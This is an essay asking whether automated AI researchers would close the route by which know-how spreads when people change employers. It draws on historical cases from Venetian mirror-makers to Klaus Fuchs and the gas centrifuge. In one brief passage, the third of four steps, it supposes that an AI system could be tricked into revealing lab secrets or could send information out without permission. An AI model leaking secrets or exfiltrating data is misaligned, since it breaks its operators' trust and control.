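# Would AI researchers stop technical knowledge from spreading through people who change employers?

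## How knowledge travels with people, and why AI researchers might change that

The personnel route is the spread of technical knowledge through people who move to, or talk with, another firm or state. A researcher who leaves one AI company for a competitor takes with her what she remembers of the first company's methods, including the experiments that failed. A competitor cannot hire away an AI system that does the same research. If such systems took over most of the work, followers might lose a route by which they have often caught up with leaders, and a leading company might stay ahead for longer.

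The question arises mainly for frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the best current capability. A frontier lab's lead over a follower, or the follower's lag, is the time between the lab reaching a capability and the follower reaching it. The two lab assets that matter most to a follower are model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An automated researcher is an AI system that does AI research work a human researcher would otherwise do.

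### Written and tacit knowledge

Where a researcher works matters because papers and manuals often leave out some of what a rival needs. Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person can use but has not written down and may be unable to put fully into words. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea. The sociologist Harry Collins applied it to laboratory work in *The TEA Set* (1974), which traced how physicists in Britain learned to build a new kind of laser.

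The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser is a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure. At that pressure an electric current tends to arc through the gas, but the laser needs an even discharge. The TEA laser avoids arcs by sending the current across the tube, at right angles to the beam, in pulses too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran such a laser early in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The device was not large, its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days.

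In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members at length, and later those of the North American laboratories that had supplied the technique. Success was easy to recognise, since a laser either works or does not. Nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried and the sources included preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had all had contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a transfer of staff. People told him of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

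Some of this was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove the achievement but never enough for a reader to repeat it. Hosts who welcomed visitors would answer their questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. The builders also left out some details because they did not know these mattered. One laser's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which physicists then thought insignificant. In another case, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. A second filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

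Collins acknowledged that he chose the TEA laser partly because it suited his argument. The work was experimental, and the field was so new that little of the craft had entered anyone's training. He did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from published articles alone. Later articles were far more detailed, and one included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though an American group that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors.

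A second case involved a much longer delay. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, a number that indicates how long a crystal rings after being struck. A group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for about twenty years, while nobody in the West had got much past 50 million. In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still could not reproduce the results. He returned the following summer, and after another week's work together they measured a value above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. The delay was only partly due to missing know-how, since some Western physicists had also doubted the Russian figures. The visits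 helped reduce that doubt as well, and the Glasgow team came to believe the results well before it could reproduce them.

Collins distinguishes several kinds of knowledge that a visitor can pick up from a host. Some are tricks that the host has kept back or that a journal had no room for. Others go unsaid because the host and visitor focus on different variables, so the right question never comes up. There are also things a person has to point at or feel, and habits that affect the result without anyone having noticed. The most extreme kind is an ability like speaking one's native language, which people use without knowing how they do it. Much of this knowledge becomes routine as scientists find out which details matter or manufacturers build the whole procedure into a machine, so personal contact matters most while a technique is new.

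Skill that exists only in people can also be lost when they die. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in an important, though qualified, sense have uninvented the bomb.

AI research only partly resembles laser-building. Some of what researchers take to a new employer is easy to pass on. Code runs on a rival's computers much as it ran on the original ones, and a training trick that can be explained in two sentences needs no apprenticeship. Such knowledge is tacit only in the weak sense that the lab has kept it secret. Researchers also take with them a feeling for which experiments deserve scarce computing time and which early signs mean that a large training run is going wrong. This is probably closer to the tacit knowledge Collins found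 among laser builders.

### Ways out of the laboratory

Technical knowledge most commonly travels with people when they change jobs. A researcher may also leave to found a new firm, which starts with knowledge that an established company paid for. Skilled workers who emigrate take their knowledge across a border, often for reasons unrelated to their employer. Defectors move to an adversary against the wishes of the state they leave. An adversary may also capture scientists, as when a victorious army takes them home. Insiders who spy stay in their jobs and pass on documents or descriptions, perhaps for years. Researchers can also share knowledge in conversation, for example at a conference, without being disloyal or leaving their jobs.

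Conversation is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in employment records. Collins mapped twelve links through which useful information about the TEA laser had passed, and only four involved someone spending a long period at the source laboratory. A rule against changing employers would not have blocked most of those links. But a person who moves permanently can keep correcting the new employer's mistakes, which a single conversation or a set of stolen papers cannot do.

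Knowledge also spreads without a person to carry it:

- Publication puts methods into print, or at least the news that something is possible, and that news has a value of its own. One physicist told Collins that helium–neon lasers take so much patience to start that nobody would believe in them without knowing that they work.
- In reverse engineering, a follower examines a finished product, or studies how it behaves, to work out how its maker built it.
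- Purchase of equipment brings in know-how that the manufacturer has already built into the machine; one British laboratory bought a TEA laser after failing to make its own.
- Theft of files, whether over a network or from a building, yields designs, code or model weights.
- Independent discovery requires no leak at all. A British laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the TEA laser.

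In AI, several of these channels operate at once. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) discussed how Chinese AI companies follow so closely behind American ones. One method is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of that model's abilities. Toner judged several other factors at least as important. She listed cyber intrusions and insiders among the threats, but insisted that Chinese engineers are innovative in their own right. It is therefore hard to tell from a follower's progress alone how much of it came through people.

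### What a follower needs in order to learn

A follower also has to be able to use what reaches it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. This ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cite, among other evidence, an experiment in which students who had already learned Pascal did much better at learning LISP than students for whom LISP was their first programming language. Firms build up absorptive capacity in a similar way, often as a by-product of their own research or manufacturing. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to recognise valuable new knowledge in it, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout.

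Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm could only partly gain the capacity to absorb outside knowledge by hiring, because new technical staff take considerable time to become useful, especially in product and process development, and need competent colleagues who know the firm's routines and particular needs. Collins moved towards a related view in his 2010 book. As Taber (2013) summarises it, the craft knowledge that sometimes fails to spread between laboratories belongs to a community more than to any individual. A departing researcher may therefore take less knowledge with her than her old employer fears.

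For AI, the requirement extends to hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is worth little to anyone without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. Hiring people from other labs should therefore do most to narrow gaps between labs that are already close, and fairly little for a company or state that starts far behind.

### The claim in four steps

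*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, among others, argues that automated researchers would keep secrets better than people because AI systems cannot leave their workplace and a company can monitor them completely and erase their memories. Getting from better secrecy to a longer lead takes four steps, any of which can fail even if the others hold.

1. People have carried a large share of the knowledge that spread. The TEA laser is a case in which contact with people was decisive, but a handful of striking cases does not establish a share. Spies and emigrants make memorable stories, and followers may have learned more from products and publications. It also matters how soon they would have worked things out anyway. If the answer is six months, then closing the personnel route gains the leader about six months.

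2. AI will replace the people who hold the knowledge. This is a stronger condition than AI doing most of the work. Automated researchers might write all the code and run every experiment while a few dozen people read the results and decide what to try next. Those people could still resign, found companies and talk to friends. Each of them might also know more about the whole project than a specialist on a large human team ever did.

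3. AI researchers will not carry the knowledge out. An automated researcher has no career to pursue elsewhere, so the ordinary job change does disappear. Disclosure might not. An outsider could trick a system into revealing what it has seen, or the system could send information out of the lab without permission. Whether a lab can prevent this depends on its security and on how reliably the system behaves, and the absence of resignations settles neither.

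4. No other route will make up the loss. Followers who can no longer hire a leader's staff may spend more on intrusion, distillation or their own research. The knowledge also changes its form. A human expert's tacit skill exists in no file, which is why rivals have had to recruit the expert. An automated researcher's skill resides in model weights and in the records and software around them, and a thief can copy all of those in full. A follower with capable automated researchers of its own might also need only a hint, or no leak at all, to rediscover a method that once took years to find.

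## Before 1850: craftsmen who carried trades abroad, and states that tried to stop them

Before about 1850, a ruler who wanted a foreign industry usually tried to hire the people who worked in it. Printed descriptions of a trade were scarce, and much of the skill was hard to put into words. Four transfers from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries give an idea of how long it took to copy an industry and what was needed besides the workers.

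### Mirrors and porcelain

In the mid-seventeenth century Venice supplied Europe with its best mirrors. The glassmakers worked on the island of Murano, and the Republic forbade them to practise their craft abroad. Venice had dominated the trade for about 150 years when Jean-Baptiste Colbert, finance minister to Louis XIV, set out to bring it to France.

In June 1665 a recruiter for the French found some willing men on Murano. Zecchin's *Le avventure dei vetrai muranesi emigrati in Francia* follows three glassmakers who had helped to beat up a priest and accepted the French offer because they feared arrest. From that August, about ten Murano men worked in France for almost three years. They did not want to teach the French, but they gave away their secrets when drunk. After one of them died, the others became frightened and went home. Venice had promised not to punish them, to pay their travel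 costs and to let them open a factory with money from the mirror-makers' guild. It did not keep that last promise, and the three men's business failed. In 1670 they tried to return to France, but Colbert refused to take them.

His refusal suggests that French workers could by then manage alone, about five years after the first lessons, though he may have had other reasons. The Paris works that the Venetians joined was also a large, state-backed enterprise, with a royal charter and more than 400 employees, according to a plaque transcribed in the Historical Marker Database's *Manufacture de Glaces de Reuilly / Reuilly Mirror Factory*. In 1688 the French patented a method that no Venetian had brought them. The International Institute of Social History's *Mirror Makers* describes how Murano's workers blew glass into cylinders and stretched these flat by hand, while the French poured molten glass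 onto a large surface and polished it. The French method allowed much larger mirrors, and it put France ahead of Murano within a generation.

Porcelain had taken far longer to copy. Europeans had bought it from China for centuries but could not tell from the finished ware which materials went into it or how hot the kiln had to be (about 1,400 °C). Johann Friedrich Böttger and Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, working for the ruler of Saxony, found out how to make it in 1708, and a royal factory opened at Meissen in 1710.

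Claudius du Paquier, an official at the imperial court, founded a rival factory in Vienna in 1718. He first hired Christoph Conrad Hunger, a Meissen gilder who said he knew the recipe but could not produce porcelain. Hunger's failure resembles those Collins heard of among laser builders. Du Paquier succeeded in 1719, after Samuel Stölzel, who had run kilns at Meissen, joined him. This ended Meissen's monopoly after about nine years. Vienna also needed the right white clay, which it bought from Saxony. Stölzel returned to Meissen in 1720 and spoiled materials and moulds before he left, but the Vienna factory recovered and stayed in business until 1864.

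### The Huguenots in Prussia

The Huguenots, French Protestants who fled after Louis XIV outlawed their religion in 1685, moved in far larger numbers than the handful of men in each of these two stories. About 200,000 left France, and between 16,000 and 20,000 of them went to Brandenburg-Prussia, a country of about 1.5 million people. They brought many trade secrets. One refugee knew a special way of dyeing cloth, another could print on cotton, and others introduced a loom that replaced the hand-knitting of stockings. An eighteenth-century author listed 46 trades they had brought to Brandenburg, though he was writing on the king's orders and may have flattered royal policy.

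Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, tested whether this knowledge still made a difference a century later. Prussia kept yearly lists of its French colonists, which gave him the number of Huguenots in each town in 1700. A government register of 1802 gave him the output, workers, looms and raw materials of 750 textile manufactories, workshops that produced in quantity for wholesale, in 342 towns. He combined the two in an equation for each manufactory's output:

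ln(output) = α + β₁ ln(workers) + β₂ ln(looms) + β₃ ln(materials) + φ × (Huguenot share of the town) + other town characteristics

Hornung estimated that each extra percentage point of Huguenots in a town's population in 1700 went with about 1.5 per cent more output from the same inputs in its manufactories in 1802. Huguenots averaged 5.8 per cent of the population in towns with a colony, which implies roughly 9 per cent more output than in towns with no Huguenots.

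But officials might have sent the refugees to towns that already had better prospects. Hornung therefore looked for something that affected where Huguenots settled but did not otherwise affect textile production in 1802. He chose each town's population losses in the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648. Plague caused many of these losses, and the authorities later steered refugees towards the emptied towns. He used the losses to predict each town's Huguenot share, then used that prediction instead of the actual share to explain productivity, a method economists call instrumental-variable estimation.

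The instrumental estimates mostly agree with the ordinary ones but are less secure. Figures for wartime losses survive for only 71 of the towns, with 186 manufactories. For these, the instrumental estimate was 1.67, against an ordinary estimate of 1.59. Two versions that took the losses from a single handbook gave about 3.4. In all three, wartime losses predicted settlement only weakly. The usual test statistic ranged from 3.7 to 5.7, and economists generally want at least 10. The statistic reached 15.4 in a version that used the number of Huguenot textile workers instead of the Huguenot share. That version's estimate also agreed with its ordinary counterpart, though with a wide margin of error.

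Other checks support Hornung's reading. He found no significant Huguenot effect across 694 manufactories outside textiles, except in soap, which Huguenots had made for washing wool. Wartime losses were also unrelated to a town's size before the war, its markets or its place on trade routes. The link between Huguenots and later textile productivity looks solid, but the case that Huguenots raised that productivity depends partly on a weak instrument.

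The benefit came slowly. Prussian rulers paid Huguenots to set up large manufactories, and many closed soon after the subsidies ran out, mostly because few Prussians could afford luxury cloth. Of the 402 textile manufactories with founding dates in a 1769 list, only one was founded before 1700. But many subsidy contracts had required the owners to train local apprentices, and when a large manufactory closed, smaller and more successful workshops took over its equipment. Hostility from Lutheran and Catholic neighbours probably slowed the exchange of skills further.

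Even in 1802, manufactories were less productive the further they stood from a Huguenot colony. After a century, the knowledge had still not spread evenly across one country. Hornung suggests that tacit skill and costly travel may explain this, but so may the advantages textile firms gain from clustering, which could preserve an early lead after everyone had learned the methods. The study compares only Prussian towns, so it cannot measure how quickly Prussia gained on France.

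### Spinning machines in Rhode Island

Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in England in 1769. Its pairs of rollers drew out the cotton, each pair turning faster than the one before, and its spindles twisted the fibres into yarn. The patent expired in 1783, after which any British manufacturer could build the machines. Americans wanted the machines too, and formed societies to attract skilled immigrants. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, bought spinning machines built by local craftsmen but could not get them to work well enough to use.

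Samuel Slater served his apprenticeship in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, Arkwright's former partner, and learned to manage a mill as well as its machines. He sailed for New York in 1789, aged 21, and by the usual account carried no drawings. Early in 1790 he began work for Brown's firm at Pawtucket. By December, less than a year after he arrived there and more than twenty years after Arkwright's patent, he had Arkwright-type machines spinning. He depended on Brown's money, a river to drive the machines, and local metalworkers and carpenters who could make the parts.

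Slater's role was typical of the industry. Jeremy's *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry* finds that new cotton technology moved between Britain, France and the United States mainly with migrant artisans. The host country then had to adapt the machines to its own conditions, and Americans sold some of the resulting inventions back to Europe.

### Britain's attempt to keep artisans and machines at home

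Slater left in defiance of British law. Parliament had passed the first general ban on artisans' emigration in 1719, after the financier John Law recruited between 200 and 300 people, including wives and apprentices, to work in France. A second act followed in 1750. The Gazette, the government's official journal, printed a notice warning artisans and recruiters of the penalties:

| Offence | Act of 1719 | Act of 1750 |
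|---|---|---|
| Enticing an artisan abroad, first offence | Fine of up to £100 and three months in prison | £500 for each artisan and twelve months in prison |
| Enticing an artisan abroad, repeat offence | Fine at the court's discretion and twelve months in prison | £1,000 for each artisan and two years in prison |
| Staying abroad more than six months after an official warning to return | Loss of land, goods, the right to inherit and the king's protection | No new penalty |
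| Exporting tools of the wool or silk trades | None | £200 and loss of the tools |

A magistrate could also demand security from an artisan who was preparing to leave, and jail him if he refused. At first the government worried most about iron founders and watchmakers. According to a history published by Grove Atlantic, foreign spies turned mainly to textiles after mid-century. Between 1774 and 1786, Parliament extended the export bans to cotton, linen and metalworking equipment, among other things.

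The laws had some effect. British diplomats talked many of Law's artisans into coming home, although some of the recruitment's organisers soon went back to France. Recruiters feared arrest, and the courts tried some of them. But port officials could rarely tell a skilled spinner from a labourer, and about 100,000 people emigrated from Ulster alone to the United States between 1783 and 1812. Historians have traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who settled in France between 1710 and 1800. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) used the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the enforcement from the 1780s, and concluded that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, however ingenious the officials were. The Board made limited efforts until about 1807 and then largely gave up. When unemployed gunmakers in Birmingham wanted to take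 their tools to America in 1812, the Board suggested finding them government work.

The penalties also kept some emigrants from coming back. William Huskisson, president of the Board of Trade, told Parliament in 1824 that many artisans abroad would have returned when trade declined if they had not thought themselves outlaws. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration that year. Textile manufacturers objected to helping foreign competitors, so it kept the ban on exporting machinery, which lasted until 1843.

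Jeremy traces this odd compromise to a disagreement about whether the technology resided in the machines or in the workmen. The radical politician Joseph Hume thought it would make more sense to export the machines and keep the workmen. Manchester's machine-makers, however, had divided their work among several specialised trades, so they believed that no single emigrant could take much with him. The Board of Trade licensed many machine exports, refusing only about one in ten of the 2,098 applications it received between 1825 and 1843. Witnesses told Parliament in 1824 that smugglers charged 15 to 20 per cent of a machine's value to get it to northern France. For a French buyer, the export ban therefore worked rather like a tariff of that size. Parliament ended the ban in 1843.

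It is hard to say how much time the bans gained for Britain, because other countries had other reasons to be slow in adopting its techniques. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy's study of Philadelphia, found that markets and technical constraints affected the timing of transfers, as did efforts to encourage or prevent them. French ironmaking was perhaps 35 years behind British practice around 1817, but the two countries had been at war for most of the previous quarter-century. After the war, the French ironmaster Georges Dufaud hired some fifty British workers, the first of them in 1820, when emigration was still illegal. He later told a government inquiry that the Frenchmen who had started the same work at 22 to 25 had not become as good, though he expected that their children would. On this evidence, the bans made each transfer more expensive and riskier,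 and may have delayed some by a few years, but training, capital and demand probably accounted for more of the lag.

That judgement could underrate the bans, since successful transfers are much easier to find in the record than failed ones. Slater became rich and famous, but a spinner who stayed in Derbyshire for fear of losing his inheritance left no record, and nor did most of those who emigrated and found no backer. Nobody counted the artisans who crossed the Channel, and the surviving memoirs come mostly from skilled men who did well. Hornung's data have the same gap, because the register of 1802 lists only manufactories still working and so omits the Huguenot ventures that had closed. The comparison also excludes the eight towns that took in Huguenots but had no textile manufactory by then. A typical emigrant craftsman was therefore probably less useful to his hosts than Slater or Stölzel.

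## 1940s to 1970s: captured scientists, defectors and spies in weapons programmes

Nuclear and missile programmes make it easier to estimate how much time a knowledgeable person saves a country that is trying to catch up. Historians know when each country first tested a nuclear bomb, and several countries attempted the same task within about twenty years. Since the Cold War ended, historians have also been able to read much of what Soviet spies handed over.

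### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, came to the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 with a team of British scientists. He worked on the plutonium bomb that the United States later dropped on Nagasaki. The bomb used implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. MacKenzie (1996) recounts in *Knowing Machines* that Fuchs met a Soviet courier in Santa Fe in June 1945 and gave him a description and detailed diagram of the bomb.

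Fuchs also told the Soviets why the Americans had to rely on implosion. They had first planned to use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 they discovered that plutonium from a reactor gives off so many stray neutrons that such a bomb would probably go off too early and fizzle. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure at the time, the historian David Holloway notes in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Without Fuchs, they might have found the problem only after their own reactor was running.

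The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the project, said in a conversation described in Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017) that spies had saved it one or two years at most. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, gives 1951 or 1952 as the likely date of a Soviet bomb built without any intelligence, which implies that intelligence saved roughly one and a half to three years. Flerov had some reason to choose a low figure, since Soviet scientists and intelligence officers both wanted credit for the bomb.

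Forecasts by Americans who did not know about the spying provide a rough check. In October 1946, according to the CIA, intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Physicists cited in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* expected one around 1951. Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime laboratory in Chicago, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

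Holloway attributes much of the Soviet success to the strength of the country's own physicists. In 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of fissile uranium. They relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly. Khariton later took charge of designing the Soviet bomb. Scientists this capable could make good use of the stolen reports, and Holloway thinks they could have gone ahead without them, though more slowly.

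The project also faced delays that a description of the bomb could not shorten. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would get enough uranium. Khariton and a colleague had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reckoned that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Technical problems later shut down the first plutonium-producing reactor for a year. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project in some way, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

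Soviet secrecy also limited the value of the intelligence. One physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues that such reports existed, so he suggested promising ideas in seminars instead and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Khariton and a few others saw Fuchs's material and decided to copy the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly and knew the design worked. They still had to repeat the calculations and experiments and learn how to cast large blocks of explosive evenly.

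### Britain rebuilds a bomb from memory

Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but few of the documents. The British team had left its written records behind, and a 1946 American law ended the two countries' cooperation. When Britain began its own project in 1947, the veterans wrote a manual from memory, hoping to copy the Nagasaki bomb without repeating all the work behind it. Fuchs, whose spying the British had not yet discovered, was especially helpful. Spying had given him an excellent memory of the project, and he had taken some papers with him.

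The veterans could list the bomb's components, but none of them had worked on every part. They knew little about handling plutonium, and none knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The explosive blocks shrank unevenly in their moulds, so workers filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Britain also had to change the design because its engineers thought it too dangerous for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon. Their first plan for assembling the bomb in flight risked setting off a chain reaction.

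Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, after five years' work. The Soviet Union had taken four years after receiving Fuchs's material, with no one from Los Alamos on its staff. The British veterans may still have been useful, since Stalin gave his project almost unlimited labour and money, whereas British government departments were reluctant to release skilled staff to theirs. But the veterans clearly could not make up for those shortages. In 1944 British planners had expected to need fewer than 400 people for all their atomic research, and by early 1952 they had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

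### Rocket engineers and Qian Xuesen

At the end of the war the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the engineers who had built Germany's V-2, the first large ballistic missile. The Americans brought over about 120 members of Wernher von Braun's team, and more than 1,600 German specialists of all kinds in the following years. In October 1946 Soviet troops rounded up more than 2,000 specialists, many from aviation and other industries, and sent them east with their families. Fewer than 200 worked on rockets at Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow. Werner Albring, one of them, described the experience in his memoir *Gorodomlya Island*.

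The Americans kept von Braun's group together and eventually gave it large projects. It developed the Redstone missile and later the Saturn V Moon rocket. A version of the Redstone launched the first American satellite in 1958. Soviet officials questioned the Germans and asked them for design studies, but gave the main work to Soviet engineers under Sergei Korolev. His team flew a copy of the V-2 in 1948. The Germans, shut out of the most secret work, went home in the early 1950s. Korolev launched the world's first satellite in 1957, about four months before the American one.

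The Soviet Union therefore seems to have needed the German engineers for only a few years. They probably helped it master the V-2 sooner, but their contribution is hard to separate from that of the captured rockets, parts and drawings. The United States also had its own rocket engineers, and people outside von Braun's group designed most of its first intercontinental missile, the Atlas.

Soviet officials gave captured experts more responsibility where Soviet industry lacked a process. About 200 Germans worked on uranium enrichment and other parts of the atomic project. Nikolaus Riehl, who had produced uranium metal for Germany's wartime project, played a leading role in setting up a Soviet plant to make it. After the Soviet atomic test in 1949, he became the only German to receive the Soviet Union's highest civilian honour.

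Qian Xuesen spent twenty years in the United States and took the knowledge he acquired there to China. *Representing the Life of an Outstanding Chinese Aeronautical Engineer* (Krige, 2018) describes how he completed a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 1939 and helped to develop the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He also went to Europe near the end of the war to study German rockets. In 1950 the American government accused him of communist ties and withdrew his security clearance. It then prevented him from leaving for five years, and by the end of that period many of the secrets he knew were out of date.

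When Qian reached China in 1955, his training and his experience of running research were probably worth more than any particular secret. He soon took charge of the country's new missile institute, but it is hard to say how many years he saved China. The Soviet Union supplied China with missiles and advisers until 1960, and China's first successful missile, launched that year, was a copy of a Soviet one. China successfully flew a missile of its own design in 1964. Qian had to train many of the engineers who built these weapons, which suggests that China would have struggled without someone like him.

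### The gas centrifuge

The gas centrifuge spread through a longer chain of people. The machine enriches uranium, which means it raises the share of uranium-235, the kind most useful for bombs. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of it, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it very fast inside a cylinder. The heavier molecules collect near the wall, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the centre. A plant passes the gas through many centrifuges, each enriching it a little further. The hard part is building a thin cylinder that can spin that fast for years without shaking itself apart.

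Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, spent the war as a flight instructor and a researcher on radar and propellers. Soviet forces captured him in 1945 and sent him to a special camp for prisoners with technical skills, according to History News Network's *Who Invented the Centrifuge?*. He joined a group of about 60 captured Germans and Austrians who led the Soviet development of the centrifuge, according to an account on the website of EPFL, a Swiss university. Their centrifuge's cylinder stood on a needle-like bearing, and a magnet held the top steady, so there was very little friction.

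Zippe returned to the West in 1956 without drawings. Between 1958 and 1960 he rebuilt the centrifuge from memory at the University of Virginia, in much less time than the group had needed to develop it, partly because he had built the machines with his own hands. Other returning prisoners also shared what they knew. The National Security Archive, an American research institute, has released an early CIA report on the Soviet centrifuge that draws on an interview with one of them.

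The technology then spread among allies. Krige (2012), in *Hybrid knowledge*, studies British and American engineers who developed a centrifuge together in the 1960s. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to pool their own work, and formed a company, Urenco, to enrich uranium.

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors from 1972 to 1975, where his work included translating technical documents. He took centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers back to Pakistan, which was making highly enriched uranium by the early 1980s. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

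A country may not need someone with Khan's experience to build centrifuges. Union Carbide, a contractor for the American atomic programme, found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a centrifuge plant in secret, but would need help from a more experienced country to do it quickly. R. Scott Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state could make a basic centrifuge of the 1960s type without foreign help. In a history of the machine quoted in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), he counts at least twenty countries that have built or acquired the technology. If Kemp is right, Khan probably saved Pakistan years of work on a technology it could have developed without him.

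### Could people forget how to make the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons depends on how much of a designer's skill has not been written down. Their first example is Los Alamos, where lectures to the first recruits in April 1943 already set out the basic idea of the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had estimated that about six people could solve the theoretical problems, but within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of their work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and making them detonate at every point almost simultaneously.

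MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but said that even these left out important physics. They were fairly pleased when a test came within 25 per cent of the predicted yield. A new designer with a suitable background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One veteran had tried to write down what he knew in a secret textbook and given up. The United States had only about fifty to seventy experienced designers in the late 1980s.

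MacKenzie and Spinardi thought this unwritten judgement might disappear after about two generations without design work. Later engineers would then have to reinvent much of it, even if they had the documents. Designers had a motive to stress its importance, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, but the minority who supported a ban also thought it mattered.

The laboratories had already experienced something similar during a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. Some senior staff left, and those who remained came to trust their computer programs more. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. This is evidence that skill can weaken within a few years, although these weapons were far more delicate than the first bombs.

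Countries that built a bomb with little help from experienced designers provide a harder test of the argument. MacKenzie and Spinardi put together the following chronology:

| Country | Work began | First atomic test | First thermonuclear test | Significant contact with experienced designers before the atomic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | No |
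| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | No |

French physicists had helped produce nuclear materials in the wartime project, but none had designed weapons. The Soviet Union provided China with a reactor, plans for a uranium plant and training for thousands of engineers. Soviet weapons designers told the Chinese much less, and their Chinese colleagues compared them to monks who would read but not speak. When two of the designers left in 1960, they shredded their notes on implosion poorly, and the Chinese could still read and use them.

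Every country in the table took longer than the United States to build its first bomb, as we would expect if much of the skill could not be copied. But none of them had American resources, and all of them had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore accept that we cannot tell from the dates how long the design work alone would have taken.

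The overseas programmes also seem to have succeeded in their first tests, which counts against a strong version of the argument. By contrast, the first two tests by Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, failed in 1953, and a third produced less than a tenth of the expected explosion. Livermore's staff could read what Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a bomb. However, the laboratory had deliberately tried new designs, while other countries had good reason to be cautious with their first bomb.

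Iraq is the best example of a country that lacked skilled people. From the mid-1970s it bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and other equipment from Western companies, and its scientists thoroughly searched the published literature. By 1991 it still had no bomb. International inspectors found that a shortage of skilled staff had held back uranium enrichment and weapon design. Another setback was an Israeli air raid in 1981, which destroyed Iraq's chance of obtaining plutonium from a French-supplied reactor.

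In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that their research did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly. South Africa had done this to some extent. MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence suggests that missing know-how makes a new programme slower and more expensive, but not that a rich country with good physicists and engineers would fail without foreign experts.

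### Knowing that something works

News of someone else's success shows a follower that the work is worth funding and can also show which approaches to drop, even though it does not explain how to build anything. In 1945 the American government published a report on its wartime atomic project, disclosing that it had produced both plutonium and uranium-235. The Soviet Union could therefore concentrate on plutonium at first without worrying that this approach might fail.

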